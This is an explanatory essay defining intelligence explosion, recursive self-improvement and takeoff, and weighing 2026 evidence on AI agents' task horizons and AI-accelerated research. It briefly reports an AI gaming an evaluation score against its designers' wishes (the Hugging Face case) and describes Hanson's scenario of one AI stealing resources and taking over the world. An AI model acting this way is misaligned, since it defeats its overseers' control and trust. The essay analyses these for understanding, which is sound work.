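# Does the rapid growth of AI agents' autonomy amount to an intelligence explosion or takeoff? Definitions and evidence

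## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The length of the tasks that agents can finish without help has grown quickly. Naam discusses the best-known chart of this growth in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It shows that the tasks AI can complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew from those that would take a skilled person a few seconds in early 2020 to those that would take about four hours in early 2026.

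AI companies now also use their agents for AI research, which raises the question of whether the rapid growth in agents' autonomy amounts to an *intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, AI progress becomes far faster because AI improves AI, and each round of improvement speeds up the next. People also ask whether a *takeoff* has begun. A takeoff is the transition from one stated level of AI capability or impact to a much higher one.

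By late 2026, observers were drawing opposite conclusions from the same months of progress. The disagreement grew after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took that estimate as their biggest single reason to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work. Naam found that agents doing everyday work inside OpenAI and Google were reliable only on far shorter tasks than the charts suggest, and concluded that the forecasts no longer reflected real work. OpenAI's research on its own models showed only a small increase in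 their rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's, according to the magazine Mother Jones.

Part of this dispute is about words. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, grants that AI has become an important input to making better AI, much as early smiths used iron tools to make more iron. But its author sees almost no evidence of AI planning and building its own successor. Two people can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether "recursive self-improvement" is happening if one uses the phrase for the smiths' kind of loop and the other uses it only for an AI that builds its successor alone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complains that people also mean different things when they discuss how much time is left.

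The rest is about facts, some of which are hard to establish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up came from AI. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, describes an older, underlying disagreement about what current systems can do. Some people think today's models match patterns in past work and cannot make the conceptual leaps that better AI would need. Others think the models have absorbed enough human ideas to try out new designs quickly and keep what works. Zittrain distrusts anyone who gives a firm timetable.

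We should ask separately whether progress is fast, whether it is speeding up, and whether AI is causing the speed-up through a feedback loop, because the answers can differ. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reads METR's findings as strong evidence that AI is already speeding up research, but thinks it "could still go either way" whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress.

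### AI agents and two senses of autonomy

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. The model receives a goal and writes out an action, such as a command that runs a test. Other software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gives up. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) similarly describes the common feature of recent agents as breaking a given goal into subtasks and carrying out each one without a person stepping in.

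There is no agreed definition beyond that. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that even the leading companies differ in emphasis: OpenAI stresses that the system does a job independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree along four properties: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the surroundings), the complexity of the goals, and the range of tasks the system can handle. On that view, a chatbot that answers a single question is barely an agent, but giving the same model a browser and a command line makes it much more of one.

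"Autonomy" can mean two things. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to complete a long or complicated job without help. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses this sense, defining autonomy as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human assistance. The other is self-directedness, which means choosing one's own aims or acting without anybody's direction.

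*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) shows how easily people confuse an AI's freedom to choose its methods with its freedom to choose its goals. Volunteers read a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In one version, a person told it to make money by hacking. In another, the person asked only for money and the AI chose the method. In the last, the AI chose both the goal and the method. Volunteers rated how far the AI had caused the outcome on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 62 when it followed instructions, about 80 when it chose only the method, and 78 when it also chose the goal. The volunteers were judging responsibility, so the result isn't evidence about how real agents behave, but it suggests that people pay more attention to an AI's freedom to choose its methods than to who set the goal.

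Measurements of task length concern only an agent's self-sufficiency. The testers write the task and decide what counts as success, so the agent chooses only its method. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. It could in principle grow from hours to months without the agent ever choosing an aim. The same caution applies to METR's study of Anthropic, which is about "well-specified tasks". The Hyperdimensional essay suggests that human researchers probably specify those tasks, working from goals that managers set.

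Greater ability also does not automatically bring greater freedom from supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats that freedom as a design decision and shows how a developer can have the same agent, with the same tools and the same request, either consult the user constantly or go ahead alone. Agents do sometimes depart from what people want. Mother Jones cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of AI putting a good evaluation score ahead of its designers' wishes. That is evidence about self-directedness that a chart of task lengths would not have shown.

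### What goes into AI progress

Better AI comes from more computing power (*compute*), better algorithms, more or better data, and the labour of researchers who find the improvements. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin attributes the jump in agents' usefulness at the end of 2025 to more data, more compute, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, which is one reason agents are better at programming than at most other work.

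Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out how the inputs combine. An algorithmic improvement acts as a "compute multiplier": it gets the same result from less compute, or a better result from the same amount. Overall capability then depends on *effective compute*:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

When two quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates (on a logarithmic scale) add. Suppose training compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three, triple their original rate. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the growth to begin with, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates that the required speedup is 2.5 to 3 times.

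Algorithmic progress depends on both research labour and compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra models this with the Cobb-Douglas function, a simple formula from economics, and gives both inputs equal weight. The pace of discovery is then proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute, so quadrupling labour without adding compute only doubles the pace. The equal weighting is an assumption made for simplicity, but it affects a good deal how much agents speed up discovery in the model, because they mainly add research labour.

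Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first. Each new compute multiplier takes more work than the last, so even steady progress has required growing inputs. In the years before AI gave much help, companies provided these by hiring more people and buying more compute.

"Compute" can mean what companies use to train models, to run experiments or to run finished models, including the agents that do research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. Hyperdimensional replies that companies have also enormously expanded the compute they use to run models. If a company gets more research done by buying chips to run more agents, AI is doing the research, but the company's spending still limits how much gets done.

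### Level, rate and acceleration

How capable AI is, how fast it improves and whether that improvement is speeding up are three different things. A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the best model scores 100 at the start, then 115, 130, 160 and 190 at the end of years one to four.

The level rises by 15 points a year for the first two years and by 30 points a year for the next two, reaching 190. Acceleration is a change in this rate, and it happens only once, between the second year and the third. In the fourth year, progress is twice as fast as in the first, but it is no longer speeding up.

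METR's headline figure compares rates in this way. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains it as two years of progress in one, with test scores rising about twice as fast from around October 2025. An intelligence explosion would require the rate to keep increasing, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot show whether it is still increasing or has levelled off.

Steady growth on a capability index can look like acceleration when it is converted to task lengths. Naam mentions a rule of thumb for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used index from the research group Epoch AI: among the models METR had tested, about five points went with a doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, a gain of 15 points a year means the time horizon doubles every four months, and 30 points a year means it doubles every two months. Even if the index rises at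 a constant rate, each year adds more hours to the time horizon than the year before. Here, "speeding up" means only that the index gains more points per year than it did, or that the *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double, gets shorter.

### Exponential and superexponential growth

Growth is exponential when its doubling time is constant and *superexponential* when its doubling time keeps shrinking. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. In the table, both kinds of growth start from a horizon of one hour and a first doubling of four months, and in the superexponential case each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

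| Doublings so far | Time horizon | Months needed, exponential | Months needed, superexponential | Length of latest superexponential doubling (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 8 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 12 | 10.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 20 | 16.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 40 | 26.1 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 32,768 hours | 60 | 31.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 hours | 80 | 35.1 | 0.5 |

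After three doublings the two cases are only about five weeks apart, a gap that the scatter in real measurements could easily hide. After twenty doublings they are almost four years apart. In the superexponential case, the doubling times in months add up to 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, a sum that never passes 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40. If the pattern held exactly, the horizon would grow without limit as month 40 approached. No real quantity does this, so the pattern has to break at some point, but the arithmetic doesn't show when. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that people disagree strongly about how much superexponential growth in time horizons to expect as effective compute rises, and that the choice can lead to vastly different predictions.

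Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal vertical distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as high as the step from 8 to 16. A rising straight line on such a chart means that the quantity grows by the same factor every month, so its doubling time is constant. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is H = H₀ × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + t/T, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Superexponential growth appears as a line that keeps getting steeper.

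Growth can also speed up just once, staying exponential before and after the change. For example, Wiblin gives a doubling time for METR's time horizon of seven months until mid-2024 and four months after that. The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' compute spending.

Growth can speed up even when its line on a logarithmic chart looks straight. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the combined revenue of leading AI companies on such a chart, and the line looks fairly straight. Yet revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 that he covers. He attributes the acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, an explanation that does not involve AI improving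 AI. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so as Anthropic's share rose, the combined growth rate moved closer to Anthropic's.

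## What "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" mean

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century. His argument takes only a few lines. Spelled out, it has four steps:

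1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that, so human intelligence falls far behind.

It is not obvious that a machine better than people at design could design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies this missing step in Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is at most as good as the best machine people can design. Because it designs better than any person, it could design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. Good also left unstated that this process would repeat, as Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

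Good also assumes that because such a machine *could* design better ones, an intelligence explosion *would* "unquestionably" follow. But a machine able to design a better one might lack the chips to build it, or its owners might forbid it to try. Nor does Good specify how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to build.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument with three levels of ability. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" means one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will exist before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+.

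Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", which stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of will or deliberate prevention. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His conclusion could therefore be true even if the explosion took decades, which is much slower than what people now debate.

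Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Some philosophers reply that a machine might copy intelligent behaviour without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since machines that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

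The second premise depends on how people build AI. If they use machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or extend the training to get a better AI. Not every method allows this. Human reproduction, for example, creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses.

The third premise expresses Good's idea. It depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, so there is no explosion even though every machine builds a better one.

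All this treats intelligence as a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this assumption the linear model and questions it. The paper argues that even very capable AI may fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that excellence at one kind of task doesn't guarantee broad ability. Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids this problem. It needs only one ability, such as programming, that makes an AI better at building systems with that same ability. If programming ability exploded, other abilities would grow only to the extent that they are correlated with it, and Chalmers considers that extent an open question. His version suits the present debate better than Good's, because an AI could become superb at AI research while remaining mediocre at much else.

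Chalmers also distinguishes greater speed from greater intelligence, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and AI systems do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. Physical limits would break this pattern at some point.

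Ord makes a similar distinction among recent mathematical models. In many of them, AI improves by running more efficiently, so each improvement supplies more AI researchers of the same ability. He calls this an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### The objection that intelligence depends on its environment

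François Chollet, who created the Keras machine learning software, rejects the view of intelligence on which Good's argument depends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes him at length. In Chollet's view, intelligence is always part of a wider system that includes a body, surroundings and a culture. He argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. He concludes that nobody can make a "brain in a jar" ever more intelligent without changing its situation.

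He also argues that general intelligence does not exist because, under the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

MIRI replies that the real world presents only a small, orderly selection of all possible problems. It illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

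(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, this rule gives heads a probability of one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. The rule doesn't need the coin's bias as an input, so it works for more coins than a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 73 per cent. But it can't detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice. No predictor works everywhere, but some work in far more environments than others. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree, and humans have enough of it to have walked on the Moon.

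Chollet's point about culture is harder to dismiss. People learn Go from stronger players and a vast record of past games, which fits his view. MIRI answers with AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached a vastly superhuman standard in three days by playing against itself. This example shows that a machine can sometimes replace a human tradition with its own practice. But few problems are like Go, where a computer can play out a whole game and determine immediately who won.

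AI research lies somewhere in between. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps, whereas advances in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. Chollet's objection is therefore weakest against claims about AI software, and stronger against the claim that every other field would speed up too.

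Chollet makes another argument, which the reply about generality does not address. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes him as saying that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns, and in practice improve linearly or along an S-shaped curve that levels off.

### The objection that improvements get harder to find

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle to the growth of intelligence itself. He offered two replies. First, small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person would not have produced anything similar. Second, even if gains in intelligence shrank, a large gain in speed could still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

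The Turing example is weaker than it seems because it compares two people facing the same undiscovered ideas, whereas each new generation of AI would face a harder set, since earlier generations would already have found the easy ones. Chan and colleagues report that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress steady has required far more research labour over time.

Their own answer to the objection is that AI could supply this labour. If better AI also means more and faster automated researchers, the research workforce grows with every improvement. Progress then speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty. Chan and colleagues think the evidence suggests that it would once AI did all the research, though they base this on limited data and simplified models. Because of physical limits, diminishing returns must eventually outweigh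 the gains from a larger workforce, but they rule out an explosion only if this happens before AI has improved very much.

### How much of the work AI does

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a helpful tool to a machine that needs no human help. Ord deliberately uses it for the whole range, from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. His definition includes both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. It applies whether the gains lead to explosive progress, only make progress some multiple faster, or soon fizzle out. By this standard, recursive self-improvement began years ago. One of his minor examples is an AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks multiply constantly.

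In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI designs and builds its successor without humans. I. J. Good had this in mind when he wrote that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines".

Much of the current dispute is about cases between the two. According to Ord, AI companies increasingly talk of having AI do "more and more" of the work of designing and building its successor. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, write mostly about the "automation" of AI research and development. This term is useful because it lets people ask what fraction of the work AI has automated.

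Dean Ball takes a similar approach in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He doesn't expect automation to arrive at a single recognisable moment, and thinks that in an important sense it is already under way. When he wrote the essay, AI models were writing much of the code at leading companies, but they were less reliable at running experiments over several days and rarely came up with interesting hypotheses. Ball doubts that they need to generate hypotheses, because a brilliant researcher could supply the idea and have many automated junior researchers test variations of it. This would not be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, because a human would still choose the direction, but it could change research enormously.

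How much of the work AI does is also separate from how fast the work goes. According to Ball, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that human-led research lets a company get about four times as much from the same compute each year. Ball imagines that large numbers of automated researchers might increase that annual gain tenfold, double it, or raise it by only a fifth, since human researchers may already have been finding most of the useful improvements.

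Ball compares the milder outcomes to a sports car that passes at 300 miles an hour instead of 200, which is a huge difference to the people inside but one a bystander might hardly notice. In his other scenario, the car teaches itself to fly. He doesn't claim to know which is coming, and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers both.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) identifies three loops through which AI can help make AI better. They differ mainly in how long an improvement takes to produce better AI. The last column of the table gives Forethought's very rough estimates, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), of how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

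| Feedback loop | What AI takes over | Longest delay | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The work of AI researchers | About 3 months to train a new model | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | The work of chip designers and other hardware researchers | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 6 |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 5, using energy captured on Earth |

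Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies hold all the data about it. Chip production would come last, since it needs capable robots. Forethought uses this order to distinguish three kinds of explosion. In a *software intelligence explosion*, better software is enough to drive rapid, accelerating progress with roughly the same stock of chips. An *AI-technology explosion* also needs AI to design better chips, and a *full-stack explosion* needs AI and robots to manufacture them as well.

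Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate after automation at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent with chip technology added and 90 per cent for the full stack. These figures are judgements that leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The full-stack explosion, which Forethought considers the most likely to accelerate eventually, also has the longest delays.

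Evidence against one loop is therefore not evidence against all of them. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and the slower hardware loops take over later. In another, software and chip design are never enough to cause an explosion on their own, and the full-stack explosion begins at the early 2020s pace of progress before becoming extremely fast.

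### Three conditions and four test cases

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. METR estimated Anthropic's pace at only 1.9 times the earlier one.

Combining this definition with the feedback in Good's argument gives three conditions:

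- **AI causes the speed-up.** If AI had given no help and everything else had stayed the same, progress would not have sped up.
- **Each round speeds up the next.** Better AI makes the next improvement come sooner, even if people add no more researchers or compute from outside the loop.
- **The total gain is very large.** Years of progress at the earlier pace fit into months.

Not everyone requires compounding. Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" whenever the feedback makes AI progress very fast, which could include one huge leap followed by a slowdown. Chan and colleagues say a software-driven explosion requires "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI can keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. This stricter definition is more helpful here because it distinguishes compounding growth, which continues until something stops it, from a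 single leap that ends once AI has taken over the available work. However, Chan and colleagues admit that it is tricky to turn into a precise test.

Four cases show what the conditions exclude.

| Case | AI causes the speed-up | Each round speeds up the next | Very large total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Barely | Too weakly to matter | Only over decades |
| Pace doubles once, then holds | Yes | No | No |
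| More compute buys the speed-up | No | No | Only if spending grows enough |
| AI leads research, at the old pace | No speed-up | No | No |

Better chips run better design software, which engineers use to design still better chips. This loop has existed for decades without an explosion, and engineers still did most of the work on each new chip. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of research, until each software advance sped up almost all of it. So a feedback loop on its own is weak evidence of an explosion, and how much the loop contributes to progress matters more.

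Now suppose AI tools double the pace of progress, and the pace then stays at that level. The effects could be considerable, but later generations of AI do not speed it up further. There may still be some feedback, with each generation's extra help only offsetting the greater difficulty of the next improvement.

If a company instead doubles its pace by filling new data centres with chips, the acceleration lasts only as long as the spending keeps growing. In practice, this is hard to tell apart from acceleration due to AI's help, because both can happen at the same time. Ball expected enormous data centres to open in 2026, just as companies began using automated researchers seriously, and thought the new chips alone might bring a jump in capabilities. But if AI designed the chips or robots built the factories, the extra compute would come from Forethought's hardware loops and count as part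 of the feedback.

Finally, AI might design and build its successor without human help, but no faster than people did, perhaps because experiments are still limited by the same number of chips. This would be recursive self-improvement in the strictest sense, but not an intelligence explosion. However, if ideas were getting harder to find, human researchers might have slowed down. Progress would then be faster than it would have been without AI, even though a chart of AI capabilities would show no acceleration.

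## What "takeoff", "fast" and "slow" mean

Unlike an intelligence explosion, a takeoff can have any cause. Its speed is the time it takes, and measuring that requires choosing a starting level, a final level and a quantity to track between them. People choose so differently that the same future can count as fast by one definition and slow by another. In the comments on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant complains that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another.

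### From human level to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is the transition from AI roughly as capable as a human to strong superintelligence, an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. Bostrom measures its speed in calendar time. Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research project AI Impacts, lists Bostrom's three speeds: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom cared about duration because it affects what people can do in response. Over decades, governments could react and engineers could test each new system before building the next, but a takeoff of a few days would end before most institutions could meet to discuss it.

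Both of Bostrom's levels are hard to recognise in practice. AI's abilities are so uneven that there may never be a date on which it reaches "human level". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, but Cotra writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version in mind. Suppose a mild version arrives in 2027, a full one in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031. People who agree on all these dates could still say that takeoff lasted four years or one, depending on which version they count from.

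Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. She imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would then bring. On the classic fast view, physical technology changes little while AI improves itself over some months, and then centuries' worth of inventions follow within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI and robots must also take over the physical work behind chip-making, so the changes build up visibly over several years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect no takeoff, because they think automation would make research only modestly faster or just stop it from slowing down.

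### A sudden jump in one place

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on their shared blog in 2008. They disagreed most about whether it would happen in a single AI. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff" or "foom", in which one AI becomes far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours and can then quickly produce technology that would take people decades. Hanson thought such a jump very unlikely.

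Hanson later set out, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), the scenario he was rejecting. It begins with one AI system and its team, both tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big improvement to the system's design, and the improved system helps it find several more. Other teams make much less progress in the meantime. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or making itself more capable, and in effect it takes over the world.

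This definition concerns the power of one project relative to all others. Hanson points out that someone can believe machines will soon be far more intelligent than people, and that a world full of them will innovate much faster than ours, without believing in foom. Foom also requires one small team to advance faster than all the others, including teams much like itself. Hanson has argued elsewhere that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months, so he hardly expects change to be slow. An industry in which every leading company speeds up together would fit his expectations, while a widening gap between one company and the rest would be evidence for Yudkowsky's.

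### Doublings of world output

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. If output never doubles within a year, most people would say there was no takeoff.

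Output growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, so doubling in n years requires yearly growth of 2^(1/n) − 1.

| Time to double | Yearly growth needed | Total growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| About 23 years | 3% | 13% |
| 8 years | 9% | 41% |
| 4 years | 19% | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% | 300% |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,500% |

Suppose annual growth is 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent over four years, and later reaches 100 per cent. Output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, so this takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3, 4, 6 and 10 per cent and then jumps to 100, output has risen by only a quarter when the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is fast. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff needs average growth of 19 per cent a year for four years, about six times the rate people are used to.

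Kokotajlo checked whether a fast takeoff in this sense has a precedent. He searched historical estimates of world output for any doubling that was not preceded by another taking at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Another such doubling probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for those periods are sparse, and neither case is much of a guide to a modern economy. The Industrial Revolution does not appear on his list, so it was a slow takeoff by this standard.

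Yudkowsky rejects the reasoning behind the test in his written exchange with Christiano (2021). Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be some sort of precursor but denies that its effects must be nearly as large. He cites AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaGo Zero, which contained little new AI technology yet broke the trend in how well computers played. He also cites chimpanzees, which share most of our brain's design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet.

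Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not trying to produce useful animals, whereas engineers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that evolution is still evidence about the underlying technology, because a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain opened up a huge range of new abilities at once. The examples show that such thresholds are possible, but not whether AI has one ahead of it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

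The dispute affects what economic statistics can show. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its old trend until AI abruptly ends the world as we know it. He would therefore expect ordinary growth even shortly before a takeoff, as would someone who expects no takeoff at all.

### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, Davidson tried to define takeoff by what AI is able to do rather than by its observed effects on the economy. In his definition, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that a human brain does, such as a plumber interpreting what she sees under a sink.

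"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computers to run the number of copies of the AI needed to replace everyone doing the task. An AI able to perform half of all office work could still fail this condition because of a shortage of chips.

Davidson calls the starting figure of 20 per cent "fairly arbitrary". At 5 per cent, a single success such as self-driving vehicles might start the takeoff, whereas by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy. He values the starting level at roughly $10 trillion a year. That is a fifth of what workers received when he wrote, which was about half of the world's output of about $100 trillion.

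His best guess was that this takeoff would last three years. He gave a one-in-ten chance that it would last less than about four months, and the same chance that it would last more than twenty years. When he counted only the tasks in AI software and hardware research, his best guess rose to five years. These tasks will probably be easier to automate than most, so AI reaches 20 per cent of them earlier, which makes the takeoff longer.

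He also expected less than a year to pass between AGI and superintelligence. His takeoff ends at roughly the level where Bostrom's begins, so the same forecast gives a takeoff of about three years by his own definition and less than a year by Bostrom's.

Davidson considered using economic growth instead, for instance the time it takes for yearly growth to rise from 5 to 30 per cent. Growth is much easier to measure, but he worried that AI's capabilities could explode while bottlenecks kept the economy from changing much. His own measure is harder to apply because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to test AI on, and any such list would keep changing as new kinds of work appeared.

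### Speed and smoothness

Takeoff can be smooth, with each new system only a little better than the last, or it can include a sudden jump. People often call a smooth takeoff "slow", which is confusing because smooth progress can be very quick, as Davidson's approach shows. He calculates how long takeoff lasts by dividing a distance, the increase in effective compute needed for AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent, by the speed at which effective compute grows. His best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold.

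A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years if growth is fivefold a year, and two years if it is a hundredfold. If only a tenfold increase is needed, which Davidson also considers possible, those times fall to 1.4 years and six months. Growth is continuous in all of these cases. Even assuming that progress stays continuous, he puts the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 15 per cent.

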